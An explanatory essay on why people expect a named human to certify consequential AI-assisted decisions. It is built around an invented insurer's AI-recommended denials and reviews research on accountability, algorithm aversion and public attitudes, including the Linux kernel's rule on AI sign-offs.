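# Why people still expect a human to certify consequential decisions made with AI

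## What a human sign-off does

In human certification, or sign-off, an authorised, named person approves a particular decision or piece of work and accepts responsibility for it. Judges sign sentences, engineers sign drawings and bank officers sign loan refusals. The practice is much older than computing, but it is now debated because AI systems recommend or draft many consequential decisions, and the institutions that use these systems usually still want a person's name on the result. Consequential decisions are those that materially change a person's health, money, work, liberty or rights. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* opens with a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for mistakes when a lending model approves or declines an application.

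An invented case helps show what a human signature is for. A health insurer must approve certain treatments before it pays for them, and it receives two requests. One patient's doctor asks for a knee scan, and another's asks for three more weeks in a rehabilitation hospital after a stroke. An AI system compares each patient's medical record with the insurer's coverage criteria. It recommends approving the scan, and the approval goes out within seconds. It recommends denying the rehabilitation stay, but the denial can't go out until a physician on the insurer's staff signs it, as some statutes require. The physician signs, and the insurer sends the stroke patient a denial letter.

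The denial went through case-by-case approval, in which a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The scan went through system approval, in which people at the insurer approved the software and its rules once, and its individual approvals now take effect without review. For the scan, the insurer relies on automated assurance, which is evidence, produced largely by machines, that a decision or system meets a stated standard. For instance, the insurer might have tested the software on ten thousand old requests, and it might use a second AI model to reread a sample of each day's output. The insurer can have the same evidence about the denials, but it also adds a person's signature.

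People who design such systems call a human "in the loop" if that person must approve each decision, as the physician did. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, like a nurse who follows automatic approvals on a screen and can stop one. If nobody does either, humans are "out of the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on how regulators use such people, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the first category more broadly. They count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including people who can achieve nothing there, because the law so often puts people in that position. They also warn that focusing on one decision overlooks everyone else involved. Whoever wrote the insurer's criteria for a "necessary" rehabilitation stay may have done more to cause the denial than the physician who signed it.

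### Four functions of one signature

Most obviously, a signature can indicate that someone checked the content. Suppose the AI system overlooked a therapist's note, on page 31 of the record, that the stroke patient had just begun to walk with help. A physician who opens the record may find the note, but one who reads only the AI system's half-page summary will not, because the summary gives no sign that anything was left out. The signature looks the same in either case. Crootof and colleagues divide this checking into correcting plain errors, correcting bias, and adjusting to circumstances, as when a risk model assumes that blood transfusions are available but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. For plain errors, they cite Michigan's unemployment agency, whose MIDAS software accused people of fraud and began to garnish their wages with no human involved. A later audit found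 that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with a still very high 44 percent of the accusations a person had reviewed.

A signature also commits someone to explain the decision later and to face discipline or a legal claim if it was wrong. This commitment holds even if the physician did not read page 31, and it arguably matters most then, because once she has signed she cannot reply that the computer decided. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a person responsible in this way if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A physician who signs sixty denials an hour has the power but not the time. For people in her position, they borrow two terms from earlier writers. A "liability sponge" takes the legal and moral blame for an outcome that she could not really affect. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for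 a system's failure despite having had little control over it, and who thereby shields the system and the people who built or bought it.

A sign-off also gives a decision authority. The denial is a draft until the physician signs it, when it becomes the insurer's decision even though its content hasn't changed. A retired neurologist with far better judgment could read the same record, reach the same conclusion and sign the letter, but it would have no force because the insurer never appointed her. This kind of authority comes from an office, a licence or a rule about who may decide. Whether patients accept the decision as legitimate is a separate, more psychological question, though authority and acceptance often occur together.

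Last, a signature can give the affected person someone to address. The stroke patient may want to ask why, point to page 31, or plead. A review on Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, goes further and argues that bureaucracies with great power over people owe them a hearing before someone who can understand, "on a visceral level", what a prison stay or the loss of benefits would mean. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, a US Supreme Court case, for the principle that the one who hears must be the one who decides. By that standard, a call-centre worker who reads out the reasons for the denial but cannot change it does not perform this function.

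### How the functions come apart

Small changes to the insurer's procedure can remove one function of the sign-off and leave the others in place. If the physician reads every page of the record but the letter goes out from a "Clinical Review Team" with a general telephone number, she has checked the decision, her employer knows whom to hold to account, and the denial is valid, but the patient still has nobody to talk to. If she signs in ten seconds but the letter gives her direct line and she can reopen the case, she hasn't checked the decision before signing, though she may do so later if the patient rings and mentions the therapist's note. If she does everything well but her licence has lapsed, the denial may be medically right and have no legal force.

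A person can also remain the formal decision-maker while losing real influence over the decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) reviews earlier work on AI in important decisions under four headings: assistance, authority, control and recourse. The last three resemble the sign-off's functions of conferring authority, checking, and giving the affected person a way to respond. Under control, Ji notes that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes her judgment by shifting her attention and confidence. The physician who sees the word "deny" before opening a record is in a different position from one who reads the record first.

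The knee scan was approved without a signature, and the patient who got it is unlikely to mind. Nobody needs to plead against an approval, and few people will ever demand that someone answer for it. A decision that goes against the person concerned needs a sign-off to serve all four functions at once. This partly explains why a process like the insurer's assigns its physician to denials rather than approvals. It does not fully justify that choice, since an unnecessary treatment can injure a patient too.

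### The longer list

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may fill, and they say the list is not exhaustive. One person may fill several roles at once. The table compares their roles with the four functions.

| Role in Crootof and colleagues | What the person is there to do | Nearest of the four functions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, adjust to circumstances | Checking |
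| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Answering for the decision |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision acceptable | Authority, and someone to address |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person as a person | Someone to address, in part |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system | Someone to address, if this person can change the result |
| Resilience | Take over when the system breaks down | None |
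| Friction | Slow the system down | None |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | None |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody did something about automation | None |

The shorter list can reasonably omit resilience, because a pilot who takes the controls from a failing autopilot is rescuing a system, not certifying a decision. Friction is a more serious omission. A physician can sign only so many denials in a day, and that limit protects patients from an insurer that might otherwise deny thousands of claims overnight. But the protection comes from her slowness, and a legal cap on the number of denials could provide it without her.

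The warm-body role protects the signer's job. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", which keeps a place for doctors, and they point out that protecting doctors' jobs is not a good outcome if those doctors injure more patients. Professional bodies may well be right that a human should sign, but they also have an interest in the answer. The stand-in role hardly counts as a function, since the person is there to show that someone worried about automation, whether or not that person does any work. Crootof and colleagues "suspect that many humans in the loop currently play stand-in roles".

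The most important thing the shorter list leaves out is dignity. The weaker form of the argument from dignity is that a human makes a decision less objectifying by doing something useful, such as taking account of circumstances or hearing an objection, which the four functions already cover. The strong form is that it matters in itself that the decider is human. On this view, the stroke patient is wronged if only a machine judged her, even if it judged correctly and a polite person took her call. No test result could refute that claim. Crootof and colleagues report it without endorsing it, and note that dignity is hard to define and harder to quantify.

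The shorter list identifies formal authority as a separate function, which the nine roles do not. A person has formal authority when a rule gives them, and not someone else, the power to decide. Justification is the closest of the nine roles, but the physician can give excellent reasons without having the power to decide, and can make a valid decision without giving any reasons.

### Two documents that state the expectation

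The best-known statement of the expectation is a typed page, reputedly from an internal IBM training in 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The software developer Willison (2025), who tried to trace the page in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image first appeared online in February 2017, in a post by a Twitter user who gave 1979 and IBM as its source. According to Jonty Wareing, someone had found the page among their father's work papers. The Twitter user later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. Wareing also asked the IBM Corporate Archives, where an archivist searched several times and found nothing. That proves little, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The attribution is plausible, but it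 rests on one person's word and a photograph, so the page is better evidence of what people now find compelling than of IBM policy in 1979.

Its argument that a computer must not decide because nobody can hold it to account is also flawed, since this follows only if the decider and the person who answers for the decision have to be the same. A manager could let the computer decide and answer for the results herself, which is roughly what the insurer does with knee scans. The argument rightly doesn't depend on how well the computer decides, so a better computer would make it neither stronger nor weaker.

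The other document, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, is a working rule for contributors to the core of the Linux operating system. Each change they submit, called a patch, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name and email address. By adding this line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's maintainers agreed in late 2025 that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable, and the developer Sasha Levin agreed to write down the consensus, without promising to enforce it. The resulting rule is that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", on the grounds that only humans can legally make this certification. The human submitter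 must review all AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the licence, add their own line and take full responsibility.

The sign-off line on a patch serves all four functions. The submitter checks the code, answers for it, has the legal standing to certify it, and leaves an address where others can write when it breaks. Although a patch is a piece of work rather than a judgment about a person, the sign-off has the same structure as a physician's.

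The Linux kernel page no longer asks contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line, but its wording on signatures has not changed. A developer may write code with one AI system and have others review it, but still has to sign alone. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered objections to dropping the disclosure line by pointing to compilers, assembler and a text editor, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Part of the checking has also moved to machines. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a bot called Sashiko that reviews patches, and developers who run several leading AI models on each patch to filter out invented findings. Tabba's conference abstract *Citation Needed* (2026) reports that Sashiko finds real bugs but also invents them on difficult parts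 of the kernel, and that a plausible false finding is worse than a missed bug because a maintainer must spend time disproving it.

### If the machine is the better judge

Now suppose the insurer's AI system becomes more accurate than its physician. The case for having her check its denials weakens, but she can still reduce errors if she catches the system's mistakes and leaves its correct decisions alone. Let *e* be the share of the system's denials that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she catches, and *f* the share of correct denials that she wrongly overturns. Her review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

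Suppose a physician reviews 1,000 denials from an insurer's AI system, 20 of which are wrong, and catches 12 of those 20. She reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns fewer than 12 of the 980 correct denials, or about 1.2 percent. If the system improves until only 2 denials in 1,000 are wrong, and she still catches the same share, she can overturn no more than about one correct denial in 800. Few people would overturn so few. Many people believe that combining a human and a machine gives the best of both. Crootof and colleagues call this belief the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". This calculation of total errors treats them all as equal. A wrongful denial can keep a patient from recovering, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money, and someone who weighs the two differently could want the physician there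 even if she increases the total number of errors.

Greater accuracy affects each of the other functions differently. Someone must still answer for the two wrong denials in a thousand. But as the system improves, it becomes more reasonable for the physician to defer to it and seems less fair to blame her for doing so. It might be better to blame the insurer or the software's maker. Her authority never depended on being right more often than a machine, so greater accuracy does not remove it, although a legislature or an insurer that wrote the rule about who may decide can also rewrite it. The patient who wants to point to page 31 cannot know beforehand whether her denial is one of the two wrong ones, so she needs a person who can hear her and reverse the decision. It is much less clear that this person must also have signed the denial before it went out.

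## What surveys and choice experiments show

The patient who receives the insurer's denial letter never chose to have an AI system read her record, but researchers have asked other people what they would choose, in two ways. Pollsters ask for opinions, such as whether AI should decide who gets a loan. Experimenters ask people to choose between two options, such as a clinic with a doctor and a clinic with a more accurate computer. Most people tell pollsters that a human should make the final decision, but in experiments many accept a machine that is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes.

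### Stated opinion

In the summer of 2026, researchers on the National AI Opinion Monitor, a Rutgers-led project that tracks what Americans think of AI, surveyed 5,154 US adults. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI system decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent wanted no AI involved.

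For hiring, 34 percent of respondents would let AI assist as long as it did not make the final decision, which is roughly what a human sign-off offers. For parole, the figure was 26 percent. The larger group wanted AI kept out of the decision altogether, so a human sign-off on an AI system's recommendation would not satisfy them.

PureSpectrum, a market research company, recruited the respondents online rather than drawing a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. The company set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and the researchers reweighted the answers to match the US population, but these steps can't remove every difference between people who fill in online surveys and people who don't. The true figures could easily be several points higher or lower, though no plausible error would turn fewer than one in ten into a majority.

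Familiarity with AI has not made people comfortable with it so far. Rutgers reports that 72 percent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. Half say they are worried about AI, as do 48 percent of daily users.

Two older Swiss surveys show acceptance of AI falling while AI spread. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and to about 1,500 in the summer of 2023. They offered four arrangements: a human decides alone, a human decides with help from AI, AI decides but a human can intervene, or AI decides alone. The share who wanted a human to decide alone rose from 18 to 26 percent, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the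 seven situations described. Two surveys can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change, since Swiss news coverage and parliamentary debate about AI also grew sharply. In 2023, about three in four still preferred an arrangement that gave AI some part.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American AI users how much of various tasks they would delegate to an AI agent, a program that takes actions towards a user's goals. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks. In 15 percent of the ratings, people would hand over the entire task, and in 16 percent, none of it. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate emotional support, where 32 percent of the ratings were for no automation. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent and 3.43 for a human and an AI system working together, almost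 the same as the 3.41 for a human worker.

Wheeler and colleagues stress that many respondents wanted the AI to do most of the work and leave the last step to them. One asked that an agent scheduling appointments "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly reserved review or final authority for a person, while 66 percent asked more loosely for help or collaboration. Most respondents (62 percent) also had a positive attitude to AI. Most importantly, someone who approves her own dental appointment is also the person it affects. The stroke patient wants a different kind of control, because the physician who signs her denial works for somebody else.

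### What could make up for a missing clinician

In an opinion poll, people can say they want a doctor, an accurate system and government approval without giving anything up. In a conjoint experiment, they have to choose between two options. Researchers describe both options by the same list of features and set each feature at random. They can then learn how much a doctor matters to people without asking them directly. Because the features are set at random, options that include a doctor are on average like the others in every other respect, so if people choose them more often, the doctor is the reason.

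Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Each person imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a medical facility where a booth photographs it and an AI system gives an initial diagnosis. They then chose one visit from each of six pairs, all at the same price. The visits differed in how well the AI performed, what data it was trained on, and whether a clinician was present. They also differed in whether the AI had approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, and certificates from the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, and from the local hospital.

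| Change in the visit | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A clinician is present, not absent | 18.4 |
| The AI is as good as a general practitioner, not worse | 19.1 |
| The AI is as good as a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| The AI is better than a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| The training data represent the US population, compared with no information | 11.9 |
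| The AI has FDA approval | 11.1 |
| The AI has Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 |
| The AI has local hospital certification | 7.8 |

Each figure is an average over the random combinations of the other features. People had to choose one visit from each pair, so on average they chose a visit 50 percent of the time. An effect of 18.4 points therefore means that they chose about 59 percent of the visits with a clinician and about 41 percent of those without one. They strongly preferred having a clinician, but were far from refusing to be seen by a machine alone.

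If a rural clinic has the photo booth but cannot find a clinician, no single certificate would make up for the clinician's absence. If the effects simply add up, FDA approval and local certification together would just make up for it, at 18.9 points, and FDA approval with Mayo Clinic certification would do so by a wider margin, at 22.2. But Bracic and colleagues warn that their design does not let them evaluate combinations of certificates. A second certificate may add little for a patient already reassured by FDA approval, in which case the sum overstates the clinic's gain.

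The researchers conclude that the AI's performance mattered more than anything else, but this depends heavily on the starting point. The 32.5-point gain is measured from a system that is worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly install. A clinic whose system already matches a general practitioner gains only 13.4 points by making it better than a specialist. That doesn't make up for the 18.4 points it loses by removing the clinician, though a certificate from the local hospital would close the gap if the effects can be added together.

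It is also unclear what respondents expected from the clinician. Bracic and colleagues treat the clinician as a human in the loop, but the descriptions people read listed only whether a clinician was "present during the visit", not who would answer for a wrong diagnosis. Some respondents may have wanted a second look at the rash, and others may have wanted someone to ask about creams. The 18.4 points probably combine the value of both, and may not reflect any value placed on a signature. The results also may not carry over to an adverse decision, such as the denial of a rehabilitation stay, because a rash is a mild case in which nobody refuses the patient anything.

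*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to a sign-off, because participants saw whether their own health care provider had verified the AI's results. The researchers showed 340 US patients pairs of labels, varying in eight kinds of information, for a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For each of 16 pairs, the patients said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

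Regulatory approval raised trust the most, by 19.3 points, compared with 15.5 for provider oversight. Provider oversight raised willingness to use the device the most, by 17.9 points, compared with 13.3 for approval. The sample is too small to rank the two, since their margins of error overlap on both questions, so it is safer to say that these patients valued them about equally. In the rash experiment, a clinician counted for clearly more than FDA approval. The wording may explain part of this difference, because Bracic and colleagues told people outright when the FDA had not approved a system, while Zhu and colleagues left the approval line off the label.

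Two other results suggest that technical evidence may do little to reassure the public. A label reporting validation on outside patients, rather than in the developer's own setting, raised trust by less than 3 points. Proactive auditing, compared with auditing after problems arise, had no measurable effect. Specialists care a great deal about both, but patients presumably did not know why either should matter, whereas most people know what a doctor or a regulator does.

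Provider oversight mattered more to patients who were less familiar with AI. It raised willingness to use the device by 25.3 points among those who called themselves no more than somewhat familiar with AI, compared with 9.6 points among those who called themselves very or extremely familiar. The effect was 30.1 points for patients aged 55 or older, more than twice as large as for younger patients. The Swiss surveys and the Rutgers figures on worry give little support to the prediction that demand for a doctor will fade as people get used to AI. The difference by familiarity may exist because people who become very familiar with AI were less attached to doctors to begin with.

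In a second task, Zhu and colleagues showed the patients one label at a time. The patients agreed in about 71 percent of the ratings that they would trust the device's results, and in about 63 percent that they would seek a second opinion. Many people evidently hold both views.

### When people choose the algorithm

In both medical experiments, AI was part of every option. Other researchers have asked people to choose between a human decider and a machine, and the supposed demand for humans is much less consistent in those studies. Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, two American law professors, surveyed about 4,000 people for *Worse Than Human?* (2022). Each respondent considered one of four decisions: who wins a coffee-shop gift card, gets a bank loan, enters a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or pays a fine in traffic court. The survey randomly assigned a human or an algorithm as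 the initial decider and gave details such as the cost, speed and error rate of each. The respondent could then keep that decider or switch to the other.

Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* reports that 52.2 percent of people chose the algorithm overall. When one decider had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74 percent chose the more accurate one, and when both were equally accurate, people split about evenly. With no information about accuracy, 65 percent chose the human. Price mattered more than accuracy or speed. People chose the algorithm 61 percent of the time when it offered a lower cost or a larger benefit, but 43 percent of the time when the terms were equal. Higher stakes slightly favoured the human, with 56 percent wanting a person to decide on the traffic fine.

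For the bank loan, 58.4 percent chose the algorithm. Four years later, fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision on loans. Differences between the questions probably explain more of this gap than any decline in public trust in AI. Respondents who learn that the algorithm is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes have a reason to choose it. Those who hear only the word "AI" have to guess how good it is, much like the people who received no information about accuracy and mostly chose the human. Bambauer and Risch also did not offer the option of having AI assist while a person decides, and they asked people to choose for themselves, which is a smaller matter than saying how banks should treat everyone.

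Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested whether better performance eliminates the preference for humans. About 9,000 Americans compared pairs of deciders that decided on either pretrial release or bank loans. Each pair was two humans, two algorithms, or one of each. Every decider had three randomly assigned error rates. In the court version, these were the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, the share of white defendants wrongly held in jail, and the same share for minority defendants.

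The crime or loan default rate had the largest effect on people's choices, whether the decider was a human or an algorithm. Fairness, defined as the gap between white and minority people in the two error rates, had the smallest. In the court version, respondents valued closing a twenty-point gap no more than lowering both error rates by three points. They had to work out the gap themselves, so some may have missed it. They did give more weight to errors against minority defendants than to errors against white defendants.

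Even at equal performance, people on average preferred the human. This seems to contradict Bambauer and Risch, whose respondents split about evenly when accuracy was equal, but jail before trial is more serious than a traffic fine, and Bansak and Paulson also found that the preference varied a lot from person to person. The results are mixed for a court or bank that wants to replace human approval with tests. People respond to evidence of good performance and apply much the same standards to humans and machines, but on average they still prefer the human when the machine is only equally good.

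Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms people. "Algorithm appreciation" means giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from a human. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the largest attempt to reconcile the two, is a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and several Chinese universities. It proposes that people's response depends on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they think the decision needs to take account of them as individuals.

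People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and the decision did not seem to require attention to individual circumstances. Their preference for AI in that case averaged 0.27 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. In all other cases they preferred the human, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, a medium effect. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system because they feel that a medical decision requires an understanding of their own circumstances.

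The insurer's two cases fit this theory well. A knee scan is routine, and few patients care whether the system that approves it understands them. Whether a stroke patient needs three more weeks of rehabilitation depends on how she walks, who is at home and how many stairs there are. If the theory is right, better accuracy alone will not persuade her to do without a person, because it addresses only the first of her two concerns. A physician who signs without opening the record would not address the second, though she may never find out.

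The theory warrants some caution. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable the AI was and how personal the decision should be in each situation. The results also vary widely. In one version of the analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the range expected to contain four out of five new studies of the most favourable situations ran from a mild preference for humans to a fairly strong preference for AI. The supplement's list of included articles ends in 2022, so the participants were judging robots, forecasting software and recommendation systems, and most had probably never used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

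A second meta-analysis casts even more doubt on a fixed human preference. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that the resistance depends on context, changes rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Responses also varied with what the researchers called the AI, which is another reason to be careful when comparing a survey about "algorithms" with a later one about "AI".

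### What people say and what they do

People may prefer one decider before a decision and another after seeing it. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by Robots*, ran an online experiment in which either a human or an algorithm redistributed money that pairs of players had earned by doing tasks. Given the choice, 64 percent wanted the algorithm, according to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*. The data did not support the researchers' suspicion that people would choose it to escape biased humans. Afterwards, the players rated the humans' decisions more favourably than the algorithm's.

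The players' ratings depended mainly on how much money they got and on their own ideas of fairness. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022), they tolerated decisions that followed a recognisable principle of fairness, even one they did not share, but reacted strongly against decisions that followed none. The game involved only small sums. Still, an insurer's customers could agree to let software decide their claims and later complain in large numbers without having changed their minds, and a poll would record only their initial agreement. The players' tolerance for any explainable decision also suggests that a good reason can provide some of what people expect from a human decider.

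People also respond better to algorithms when they have some control over the results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people thought an algorithm was fairer when they could change how it had allocated resources. The review also covers a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, though not as fair as decisions made by humans alone. A patient who could correct her own record or demand a second reading might therefore gain some of the reassurance that the physician's signature is supposed to give. However, nobody in these studies faced a decision like hers, and adjusting a forecast gives a person much less control than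 reversing a denial would.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* pooled experiments and found that the preference for AI, where it existed, was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Some people who speak well of AI apparently hesitate when they have to rely on it. Rutgers reports growth in everyday use, but using a chatbot for tasks such as finding a recipe does not show that people would accept AI for consequential decisions such as parole.

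Bansak and Paulson describe a 2020 referendum in which Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after opponents spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. Bansak and Paulson's own respondents, by contrast, gave fairness the least weight of all the factors they saw. The vote is weak evidence about algorithms in particular, because it also decided the future of cash bail. But it shows that people can block a system whose accuracy might have won them over in a survey.

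In the Australian study *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) surveyed 275 people, most of them well educated, about summaries of medical consultations. Eighty-eight percent agreed that they would be more comfortable with an AI summary if their doctor reviewed it first, one of the highest levels of agreement with any statement about AI summaries in the survey. Yet the same participants, when they then compared an AI-generated summary with one written by a clinician, strongly preferred the AI's for its quality, empathy and usefulness, and did little better than chance at identifying which one the AI had produced.

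A patient can reasonably prefer the AI's summary and still want a doctor to read it, because a warm, well-organised text can leave out the therapist's note on page 31. But a patient who can't tell which text a clinician wrote probably can't tell whether a clinician checked it either, so she has only the clinic's word that someone did.

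## Who answers when a decision is wrong

Patients often learn whether anyone checked a decision only after it has harmed them. Suppose the stroke patient goes home without the three extra weeks of rehabilitation, falls on her stairs and breaks a hip. Her son reads her record and finds the therapist's note on page 31. The insurer tells him a physician approved the denial. The physician says she relied on the AI system's summary, and the software company says its product only makes recommendations. All three are telling the truth, but the son still doesn't know who will answer for the fall.

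### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a medical board, a parliament or a journalist, and need not be the actor's boss. This definition is narrower and easier to test than the vague compliment people often intend by "accountable", which means something like open and responsible.

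Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" because an ombudsman who can't formally punish anyone may still obtain redress, and a ruined reputation can hurt more than a fine. Transparency alone does not meet his definition. An insurer that published its denial rates every month would be transparent, but no particular body would have to question it about them.

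An AI system can now fill part of the actor's role. It can write a justification of the denial and answer the son's questions at length, although its explanation may not describe what led it to recommend a denial. But it has no savings, licence or career to lose. If the insurer stops using it, the insurer and the software company bear the loss. The system mainly lacks exposure to consequences, and making it more articulate would not change that.

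Bovens also counts organisations as actors, however, so the insurer could explain the denial to a court and pay for the harm even if no physician had signed anything. The case for an individual signature has to depend on something that organisations provide badly or not at all.

### Harms for which nobody seems to deserve blame

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, in which no person meets the usual conditions of blame for a harm because a machine chose the action. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. People normally blame others for what they could foresee and control. If a system's behaviour depends on what it has learned, neither its makers nor its users can predict each action, so it seems unfair to blame any of them for a particular harm. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference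 abstract on how the public assigns blame, notes that even the strongest believers in such gaps think people can prevent them by keeping enough control over the system.

Sceptics such as Köhler, Roughley and Sauer reply that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of these cases. A driver who parks on a hill without setting the handbrake is careless, even though she can't foresee which fence the car will hit. Likewise, anyone at the insurer could have predicted that summaries of long records sometimes leave things out, even though nobody could have known that the software would omit page 31 of this one.

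The sceptics seem right about decisions like this one. Their reply is weaker when a company has tested its system thoroughly, watched it closely and still harmed someone. But a well-tested medicine can also harm people, and a legislature can make the producer pay without proof of fault.

After a serious harm, people look for someone to punish, even if the victim has been compensated. But neither a machine nor makers who took care deserve punishment, a problem the philosopher John Danaher called the retribution gap in 2016. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the little research on whether the public wants to punish AI. In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants said they did. Yet most of them would not grant an AI system assets or independence, which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for punishment, and they doubted that punishing it would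 work as retribution or as a deterrent.

Some companies would welcome a gap in responsibility. Ungless and colleagues describe Air Canada's attempt to distance itself from its own chatbot as "agency laundering", in which a company uses an algorithm to disown a result it is responsible for. The attempt failed, and the ruling made the airline as responsible for the accuracy of the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

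### How liability is meant to produce care

The prospect of blame and compensation after a harm should make people more careful beforehand. Suppose that opening the full record costs $50 in staff time and lowers the chance of a $1,000,000 harm by 0.05 percentage points. On average, the check prevents $500 of harm, ten times what it costs, so somebody should do it.

A person who thinks only of her own losses does a different sum. If the most she can lose is 20,000, because that is all she owns or all that her employer can take from her, the check saves her 10 on average. She skips it. In general, she checks only if

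cost of the check < reduction in the chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the most she can lose.

With these numbers, the check is worthwhile for her only if she has at least 100,000 to lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't enforce a judgment for money a person doesn't have.

| Who decides whether to check | Loss they would bear if the harm occurs | Expected saving from the check | Worth 50 to them? |
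|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system with no assets or licence | 0 | 0 | No |
| A junior employee | 20,000 | 10 | No |
| A professional who would lose savings and a licence | 150,000 | 75 | Yes |
| A company that always pays for the harm | 1,000,000 | 500 | Yes |
| The same company, if one victim in twenty brings a claim | 50,000 on average | 25 | No |

Real people also care about patients, and many physicians would open the record even if nobody could ever sue them. The calculation shows only how careful the law can make someone who doesn't care about patients.

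The AI system in the first row needs no incentive, because its developer can build it to reread the record every time. But the person or company that decides whether to spend 50 on each rereading does need one. The system's lack of assets is therefore a reason to make sure that whoever configures it has enough to lose, but not by itself a reason to put a human signature on every denial.

The junior employee's signature provides little accountability because it leaves 980,000 of the harm uncovered. It can still work if her employer has to pay the rest, as employers in many countries must when staff are negligent at work. The employer then has a reason to give her reading time and check a sample of what she signs. A licence adds years of future earnings to what a professional can lose, but this helps only if the licensing board acts. If the board took away the licence and the courts took the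 savings in only one case in three, the professional's average loss would fall to 50,000 and she would skip the check too.

The last row describes a rich company that still does too little. Most patients who are wrongly denied never find the note on page 31. A company that pays for one harm in twenty has the same incentive as a much poorer one that always pays. Its wealth matters less than whether victims can find out what happened, which is another reason to want records that an outsider can read.

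### Who should pay, the user or the developer?

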